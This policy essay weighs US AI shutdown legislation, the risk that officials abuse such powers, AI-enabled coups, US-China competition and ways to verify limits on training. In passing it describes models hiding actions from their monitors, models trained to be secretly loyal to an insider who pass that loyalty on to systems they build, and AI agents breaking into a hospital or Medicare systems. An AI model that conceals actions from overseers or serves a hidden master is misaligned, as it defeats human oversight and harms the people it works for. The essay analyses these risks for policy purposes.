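Kennedy tried to pass his bill on 16 September by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul suggested that a bipartisan committee study superintelligence first, but Kennedy rejected this because it would cause more delay. The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode doesn't show how much support it had.

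Few senators expected it to pass. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*, quotes the Democrat Mark Warner: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance of action before the midterms was essentially gone.

In late November Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which members would have to reintroduce it. His own standing rose on 18 November, when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, making him the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

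Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stricter rules. The original would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as safety audits and incident reports. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. The dispute could delay a shutdown power that both parties might otherwise accept.

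Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so they would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and, in a full House, 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. Several Republicans have sponsored bills of their own, but overriding a president from their own party would be harder for them than voting for a kill switch.

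The Associated Press reports that Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. His administration has also shut down two models without any new law, so he might not want a law that adds hearings and deadlines. An agreement with him is most likely after another serious incident, but lawmakers would then have little time to argue about safeguards, which is a good reason to settle the details before one happens.

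### The case against giving officials the power

Opponents of giving government officials a shutdown power can cite a federal judge's finding in August that the Trump administration unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. If Lieu's bill passed in 2027, a member of the same administration would get the power to close any leading developer's service, and many of the bill's supporters would be giving it to a president they distrust.

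The bill's broad definitions make selective punishment easier. A model might hide some small action from its monitors thousands of times a year, and each instance could be a covered incident. If every large developer had such incidents on record, the Secretary could shut down a critic's model and leave a political ally's alone, and both decisions might appear lawful. The requirement that an order be proportionate would help a company challenge a shutdown in court, but its service would stay down during the case.

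Secrecy is another worry. Lieu's bill would require the Secretary to report each order to Congress, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require officials to publish the report. Information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A company under an order could still speak publicly and would have to notify users where practicable, but it might prefer to say little if it hoped to get its service back quickly.

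Officials can also make honest mistakes, especially in the first few hours. They may rely on a warning from a competitor that would gain customers if the model went offline. Most of the harm falls on people who did nothing wrong, such as patients turned away by a clinic, and neither Lieu's bill nor the FRONTIER Act's emergency section provides compensation for them. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster lawmakers want to prevent. This is too sweeping, because a power to suspend one account is far less dangerous than a power to disable every model, but the broadest powers do need the strongest checks.

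Another danger is that officials might use a shutdown to take control. After the June order, the Commerce Secretary decided which American institutions could use Mythos 5 again. An official who can switch a model off for everyone and then restore it for chosen customers has much more power than one who can only switch it off. The armed forces may also keep their own working copies of a model. If an order closed the public service but didn't cover those copies, the government could become the only user of a model it had declared too dangerous for others.

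People who make these arguments still have to deal with officials' existing powers. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the June order revealed enormous government power and no coherent legal standard for using it. Voting down a kill-switch bill would not change this. A narrow law could reduce the government's freedom to act if it replaced the improvised powers instead of adding to them.

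### How AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, examines the most extreme version of this danger. It argues that advanced AI could let a very small group take over a country, because the group would no longer need many other people to cooperate.

People who attempt a coup usually need soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government working and enough of the public to accept the result. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. If AI systems could control the weapons and do the officials' work, refusals like that might no longer stop a coup.

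Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen.

A head of state might replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. He could do this gradually and give sensible reasons for each step, such as saving money or keeping up with a foreign rival.

Someone inside a developer might train a model to be secretly loyal to them while it appears to serve its users. If the armed forces and government agencies adopted the model, it would be working for that person throughout the state. An advanced model might also pass this loyalty on to the AI systems it helped build.

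A few people might control a model far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it before the public, the courts or other developers had anything comparable.

Executives, like presidents and generals, can pose these risks. The head of a frontier developer may have the best model in the world for months before its release, with thousands of copies working on whatever he chooses. If he planned to seize power, a government that couldn't stop internal use of the model might have no way to intervene in time. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, at least on paper. Lieu's bill might not, because its list of measures focuses on running models and giving people access to them.

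But a president planning a coup would want the same shutdown power. He could use it to cut off the AI systems that courts, journalists and opposition parties relied on, while his own kept working. The FRONTIER Act excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, so it gives much less protection against a government than against a company. Unlawful federal activity isn't excluded, but a member of the president's cabinet would decide whether to use the emergency power.

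The scenario is speculative, and it requires AI that can do the work of many soldiers and officials with little human help. It would also be harder to carry out if several developers had models of similar quality, since the plotters' opponents could use one of the others. It is still a good reason not to let any one person, in a company or a government, decide who has access to the most capable systems.

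Davidson and his co-authors recommend making rules against using AI to help with coups, independently checking AI systems for secret loyalties, and giving several separate institutions access to powerful capabilities. These measures would complement a kill switch, because a government that could only shut systems down would have to choose between leaving a suspicious model running and depriving everyone of it.

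### Clear triggers and independent evidence

Anthropic's support for a fair, transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases deserves some weight, since companies don't usually invite regulators to stop their products. Clear rules would also protect Anthropic from another order like the one in June. Lieu's bill wouldn't provide the process Anthropic described, because the Secretary couldn't block a release until an incident had occurred, but the FRONTIER Act comes closer.

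A fair process needs triggers that companies know in advance. Homeland Security could publish examples of concealment that would justify slowing a model, suspending it or shutting it down. Commerce could state how likely a disaster must be to count as a "material" risk. If one official thinks 1% is enough and another requires 30%, the same model could be legal under one and forbidden under the other. Developers might learn to stay just below a published threshold, so officials would need some discretion to act on unforeseen dangers. They should have to explain in writing why they used it.

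Someone other than the official and the developer should examine the technical evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety measures. If one of these organisations concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. Developers would be paying their own inspectors, an old problem in financial auditing. Licensing rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report to Congress on the inspectors' independence would reduce this problem but not remove it.

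The Secretary could also issue an order even if no inspector had raised an alarm. That makes sense if the information comes from an intelligence agency or a victim of an attack. The law could then require an independent technical finding within, say, five days, and end the order if the finding didn't support it. A longer deadline would be more realistic for a complex model, but a mistaken order might then keep the service offline for weeks.

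### Who holds the keys

Requiring several people to approve an order makes abuse harder, but it can also block a justified order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each official has a 20% chance of approving an abusive order and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one, and that they decide independently.

| Who must approve | Chance an abusive order succeeds | Chance a justified order fails |
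|---|---|---|
| One official | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two officials | 4% | 19% |
| Any two of three officials | About 10% | About 3% |

Requiring two approvals out of three does better on both counts than relying on a single official. But if all three obey the same president, they amount to a single official, and the chances go back to 20% and 10%. Under Lieu's bill, the Secretary would have to consult two colleagues but could issue the order even if both disagreed.

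A judge could therefore hold one of the keys. In an emergency, American law already lets the attorney general authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but he or she must apply to a special court within seven days. An official could likewise shut down a model at once, and the order would lapse after a week unless a judge approved an extension. A developer could lose a week of sales because of a bad order, but a president couldn't keep a critic's model offline for months while the case waited to reach court.

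Lieu would send companies contesting a shutdown order directly to an appeals court, which normally works from a written record. The FRONTIER Act uses a district court, which could hear engineers explain what a model had done and question the officials who wanted it stopped. A district court is better for settling factual disputes, provided the judge can get technical advice quickly. The order should normally remain in force during a short review, because a dangerous model could cause harm before the hearing ends.

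Time limits and court review do little if officials can bypass them. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency section the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But the Commerce Department based its June order on export law, and a future official could do the same to avoid the hearing and the 90-day limit. To prevent that, Congress would have to apply the same time limits and court review to any order that shuts down a model for American users, whatever law the official cites.

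## Whether a government can restrain its developers while a rival continues

A government may have the power it needs to slow its developers and still not use it, because officials expect the rival to keep going. Trump came close to describing this position in September 2026, two days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). In the same post he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the opposition to AI.

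House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". On 26 September Trump said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he compared fears about AI to other "hoaxes" and said people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress.

David Sacks, by contrast, told developers to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". This is a fair reply to a company that could stop a dangerous project today, but it ignores the pressure that American developers put on one another.

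### Why the June order was easier

The same government took two of Anthropic's leading models offline in June, so fear of China doesn't stop officials from giving orders to developers. But that order was consistent with racing China, because officials treated the models as something to keep from foreigners and let Anthropic go on training their successors.

Other restrictions follow the same pattern. The Commerce Department's November rule on renting chips abroad cost American companies some business, but it also hindered Chinese developers. Trump said the same month that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centres outside the country, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Officials seem willing to restrain companies when they can present the restraint as a way of staying ahead, which would be much harder to do with an order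 to pause training.

Governments are also reluctant to restrain their developers for economic reasons, which would remain even without Chinese competition. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

### Whether China is running the same race

The case against slowing down assumes that China is pursuing the same goal. Kyle Chan told Brookings that China is "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning its leaders are convinced AI matters but aren't fixated on AGI. They want AI in factories, schools, hospitals, drug research and government offices. He compared this to China's earlier approach to computers and the internet.

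In a 2025 essay for The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, reached a similar conclusion. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The government's main programme, AI+, promotes AI use throughout the economy. A 2024 Party resolution on reform proposed a system for overseeing AI security.

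China has a strong base for this strategy. According to CSIS, it had about 2.03 million factory robots in operation in 2024, more than five times the American total.

There is also evidence on the other side. In April 2023 the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's leading bodies, called for attention to a kind of AI whose Chinese name can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek's founder has said that AGI is his company's goal. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) quotes an unnamed Chinese academic who said that the big Chinese companies are pursuing AGI too, but that the idea doesn't drive Party policy.

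Chinese leaders could also change their minds, or pursue military uses without talking about AGI. An Atlantic Council researcher told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its adversaries (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). Edelman thinks the idea of a race is built more deeply into Chinese policy than into American policy, where he sees it more as a justification officials add afterwards. Published plans are weak evidence that China has no secret project, because such a project would leave little trace in them.

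Available evidence suggests that the Chinese government isn't now racing to build superintelligence first, although some Chinese companies may be. This weakens the argument that any American pause would give China a decisive advantage, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers would also stop. Even a country that mainly wants better factory software will keep improving its models and may end up with dangerous ones.

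### How long a pause the lead allows

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

Neither figure measures the gap between the two countries exactly. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company may have a better model that it hasn't published. American developers also withhold some models. Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still claimed a clear American lead in November, without giving a measurement.

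Suppose China is *L* months behind and keeps working at its present speed, while American developers slow to a fraction *r* of that speed. China catches up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

| American lead | If American development stops | At half speed | At three-quarters speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |

On these figures, the United States could stop AI development for a month and lose between a seventh and a quarter of its lead, or continue at three-quarters speed for a year and still be ahead.

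The table probably overstates the downside of a pause somewhat. Chinese developers learn from American models and published research, so they might slow down once they had less to copy. Chan says export controls are already slowing them by limiting their computing power. But a pause could persuade Beijing to try seriously to overtake the United States, and some researchers might move to companies that hadn't paused.

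A short lead also limits what a pause can achieve. If American developers stop just before building a dangerous capability, a Chinese developer four months behind will reach it about four months later. Garekar reports Amodei's warning that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. If he is right, an American pause alone could delay the danger by a few months. Defenders could use that time to repair software and researchers to improve their tests, but a longer delay would need China's cooperation.

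### How China controls its developers

The Chinese government can punish a company with much less risk of losing in court than the American government faces. It stopped Ant's share sale after one critical speech. Party officials can also influence a company through its internal Party committee, its lenders and its local government. These powers make a Chinese executive less likely than Amodei to refuse a government demand in public.

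China's rules for AI itself focus mostly on what the public sees. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow interim measures. If a service can shape public opinion, its developer must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators care most about whether the service will produce banned political content. The measures don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the public in China, so regulators could miss a dangerous model that its developer uses only internally, as could American officials.

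Beijing also gives up some control when it encourages companies to publish their models, because it is less able to shut down a released open-weight model than Washington is to shut down a closed one.

Local governments can also make it harder for Beijing to restrain developers. About 80% of the competition for state support in Chinese industry takes place at the local level, according to CSIS. A city government that has invested in a developer will want it to grow, whatever officials in Beijing think about safety. In April 2025, China also passed a law promising private companies stronger rights, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke interpret as a sign of looser state control.

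However, China has been willing to slow its own developers to become self-reliant in chips. In September 2025 its internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been few Chinese orders for the more powerful H200 as the country built up its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Developers that turn down better chips will probably train weaker models for a while. If Beijing accepts weaker models for the sake of self-reliance, it might also accept them for the sake of safety.

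China therefore controls owners and public speech more firmly than the United States does, but it may have no firmer control over training and internal use, which matter most for a pause. To stop a dangerous training run, Chinese officials would need to know about it, recognise the danger and care more about that danger than about growth. Nothing in their system guarantees that they would do so sooner than American officials.

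### Countries that depend on someone else's developers

Most governments can't pause frontier development because none of it happens on their territory. A group of British MPs proposed an emergency power anyway, in a spring 2026 amendment to a cyber security bill. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the amendment would have let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and practise using it, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. In September Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords.

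On 11 September, the British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch". Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the country wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he understood the decision. He thinks a switch in one country would be mostly ineffective unless the companies that provide the models cooperated, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

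Britain can't stop a model running in Texas, but if a criminal's AI agents were running in a data centre in Slough, a British minister could stop them there. The MPs' amendment was meant partly for that case. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI and backed the amendment, said Britain isn't truly sovereign over AI if it can't "pull the plug" on a threat on its own soil. The government could have accepted a narrow power over British data centres without claiming that this power would stop AI everywhere.

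A country that depends on American developers faces the opposite risk, that it will lose a system it wants to keep. The June order showed that this can happen to allies as well as rivals. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick began to restore access, foreign organisations had to wait behind American ones, and a British hospital or bank could do nothing to speed up his decision.

The alternatives are unattractive. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a call for British firms to rely less on foreign technology, but a British frontier model would be very expensive. A company can run a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody abroad can switch it off. Edelman says some American companies do this, despite their discomfort, because it costs about 5% as much. They may still worry about hidden flaws, and their own government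 may later object.

Some smaller countries have something to bargain with. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If American developers depend on a technology from one ally and customers in another, those allies could ask for a say in emergency decisions. They would have more influence if they negotiated with Washington together rather than separately.

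### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A government that fears its rival will keep developing AI could try to agree on limits with that rival. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

Talks resumed in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Trump was publicly rejecting international control of AI at the time. On 24 September Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi stood beside him and called for AI to remain under human control.

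After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and China calls it "AI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The next day Trump said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI, saying that a country in the lead shouldn't open up its technology.

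In a speech before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* describes the same aims.

After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI must not act alone in "major military actions", but VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. China's foreign ministry mentioned only security risks and human control in general, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is also unclear whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower but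 clearer commitment that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump then announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ reports that he gave no details about what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would begin. His tone had changed a good deal since September, but nothing the two governments have announced would make any developer slow down.

The incident channel could still help if agents from an American company broke into a Chinese hospital, because a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. But officials can only pass on what they know, so the channel would not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the Medicare break-in or keeping it to itself. Each country needs reporting rules for its own developers before the other can rely on its warnings.

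### What a mutual limit would have to verify

Testing methods and incident reports don't require much trust, because neither country gives up its place in the race. A limit on development does. Each government would need evidence about four things:

- where the other country's large groups of AI chips are
- whether anyone is using them for a training run above the agreed size
- whether developers have tested their models before using them, including internally
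- whether anyone is hiding chips or training a model somewhere else.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his proposals on computing power because it is easier to measure than a model's abilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the usual threshold for extra scrutiny at a training run of 10²⁶ calculations. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, that run takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish in a month, while one with 2,000 hidden chips would need about four years.

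Inspectors could therefore concentrate on large sites, but the threshold would become less effective over time. Suppose better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, the developer with 2,000 hidden chips could build an equally capable model in less than two months. Officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would subject more ordinary companies to inspection.

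To check known data centres, Belfield describes a scheme in which an auditor sends mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that is secretly busy won't answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is calculating. If a company is secretly using 5% of the chips that it says are idle, challenging 60 of them gives a 95% chance of catching at least one, since

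1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This is an efficient way to check idle chips, but many chips are busy serving customers. The challenge doesn't show whether a busy chip is answering questions or training a new model. To find out, inspectors would need records of the chip's work or special hardware, and either might expose trade secrets. A limit on training also wouldn't cover improvements that come from running existing models for longer, including models that do AI research.

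Verification could start with an agreement simpler than a limit on training. Roytburg describes Amodei's proposal to the UN Security Council, in which countries would first agree on matters where they have little reason to cheat, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then develop ways to check each other's commitments. Such an agreement would do little to slow the race, but inspectors would gain experience before they had to check something countries had more reason to hide.

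### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes four institutions that could support such an agreement. He draws on nuclear precedents, including the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

| Institution | What it would do | Main obstacle in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Require notice and a risk assessment before large training runs, secure storage of weights, audits, and tests before release | Washington has only voluntary federal schemes |
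| International AI Agency | Set common standards, inspect compliance and help countries share the benefits | The two leading powers have agreed only to talk |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Let countries import the most advanced chips only if the agency certifies their rules | China is building its own chips |
| Allied public-private partnership | Bring the largest training runs of the United States and its allies into shared, secure sites | China could see it as an alliance to win the race |

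Access to chips is the main reason for companies and countries to join. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas controlled nuclear goods have six to 59 manufacturers. But access gives China a reason to join only while it needs foreign chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chip makers are "probably many years behind". If so, there is time to negotiate, but stricter American controls also give China more reason to catch up.

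Critics of an AI version of the IAEA object that governments don't agree about the danger of AI as they did about nuclear weapons, and that software is harder to inspect than uranium. Belfield replies that safety tests can supply evidence about the danger, and that a frontier training run needs large, visible buildings even if the finished model is only a file. The second reply is much stronger for training than for models that already exist. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if developers could build frontier models with far less computing power, or spread their training across many sites.

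The allied partnership is the hardest to reconcile with an agreement between rivals. It could end the race among American developers by combining their largest projects, and it would give allies a say in decisions Washington now makes. But Beijing might see a single well-protected Western project as the start of an attempt at dominance. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the partnership's last phase. If the main danger is a race with China, inspections should probably come before the partnership.

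Belfield expects these institutions to take years or decades to develop. The IAEA began with rules for research sites and small reactors before it gained wider powers. The American lead is only four to seven months, but domestic regulation doesn't have to wait for a treaty. Washington could require notice of large training runs and audit domestic data centres while China continued, without losing much of the American lead. It would need these checks anyway before signing a mutual limit, because a government that can't check its own developers can't assure a rival that they have stopped.
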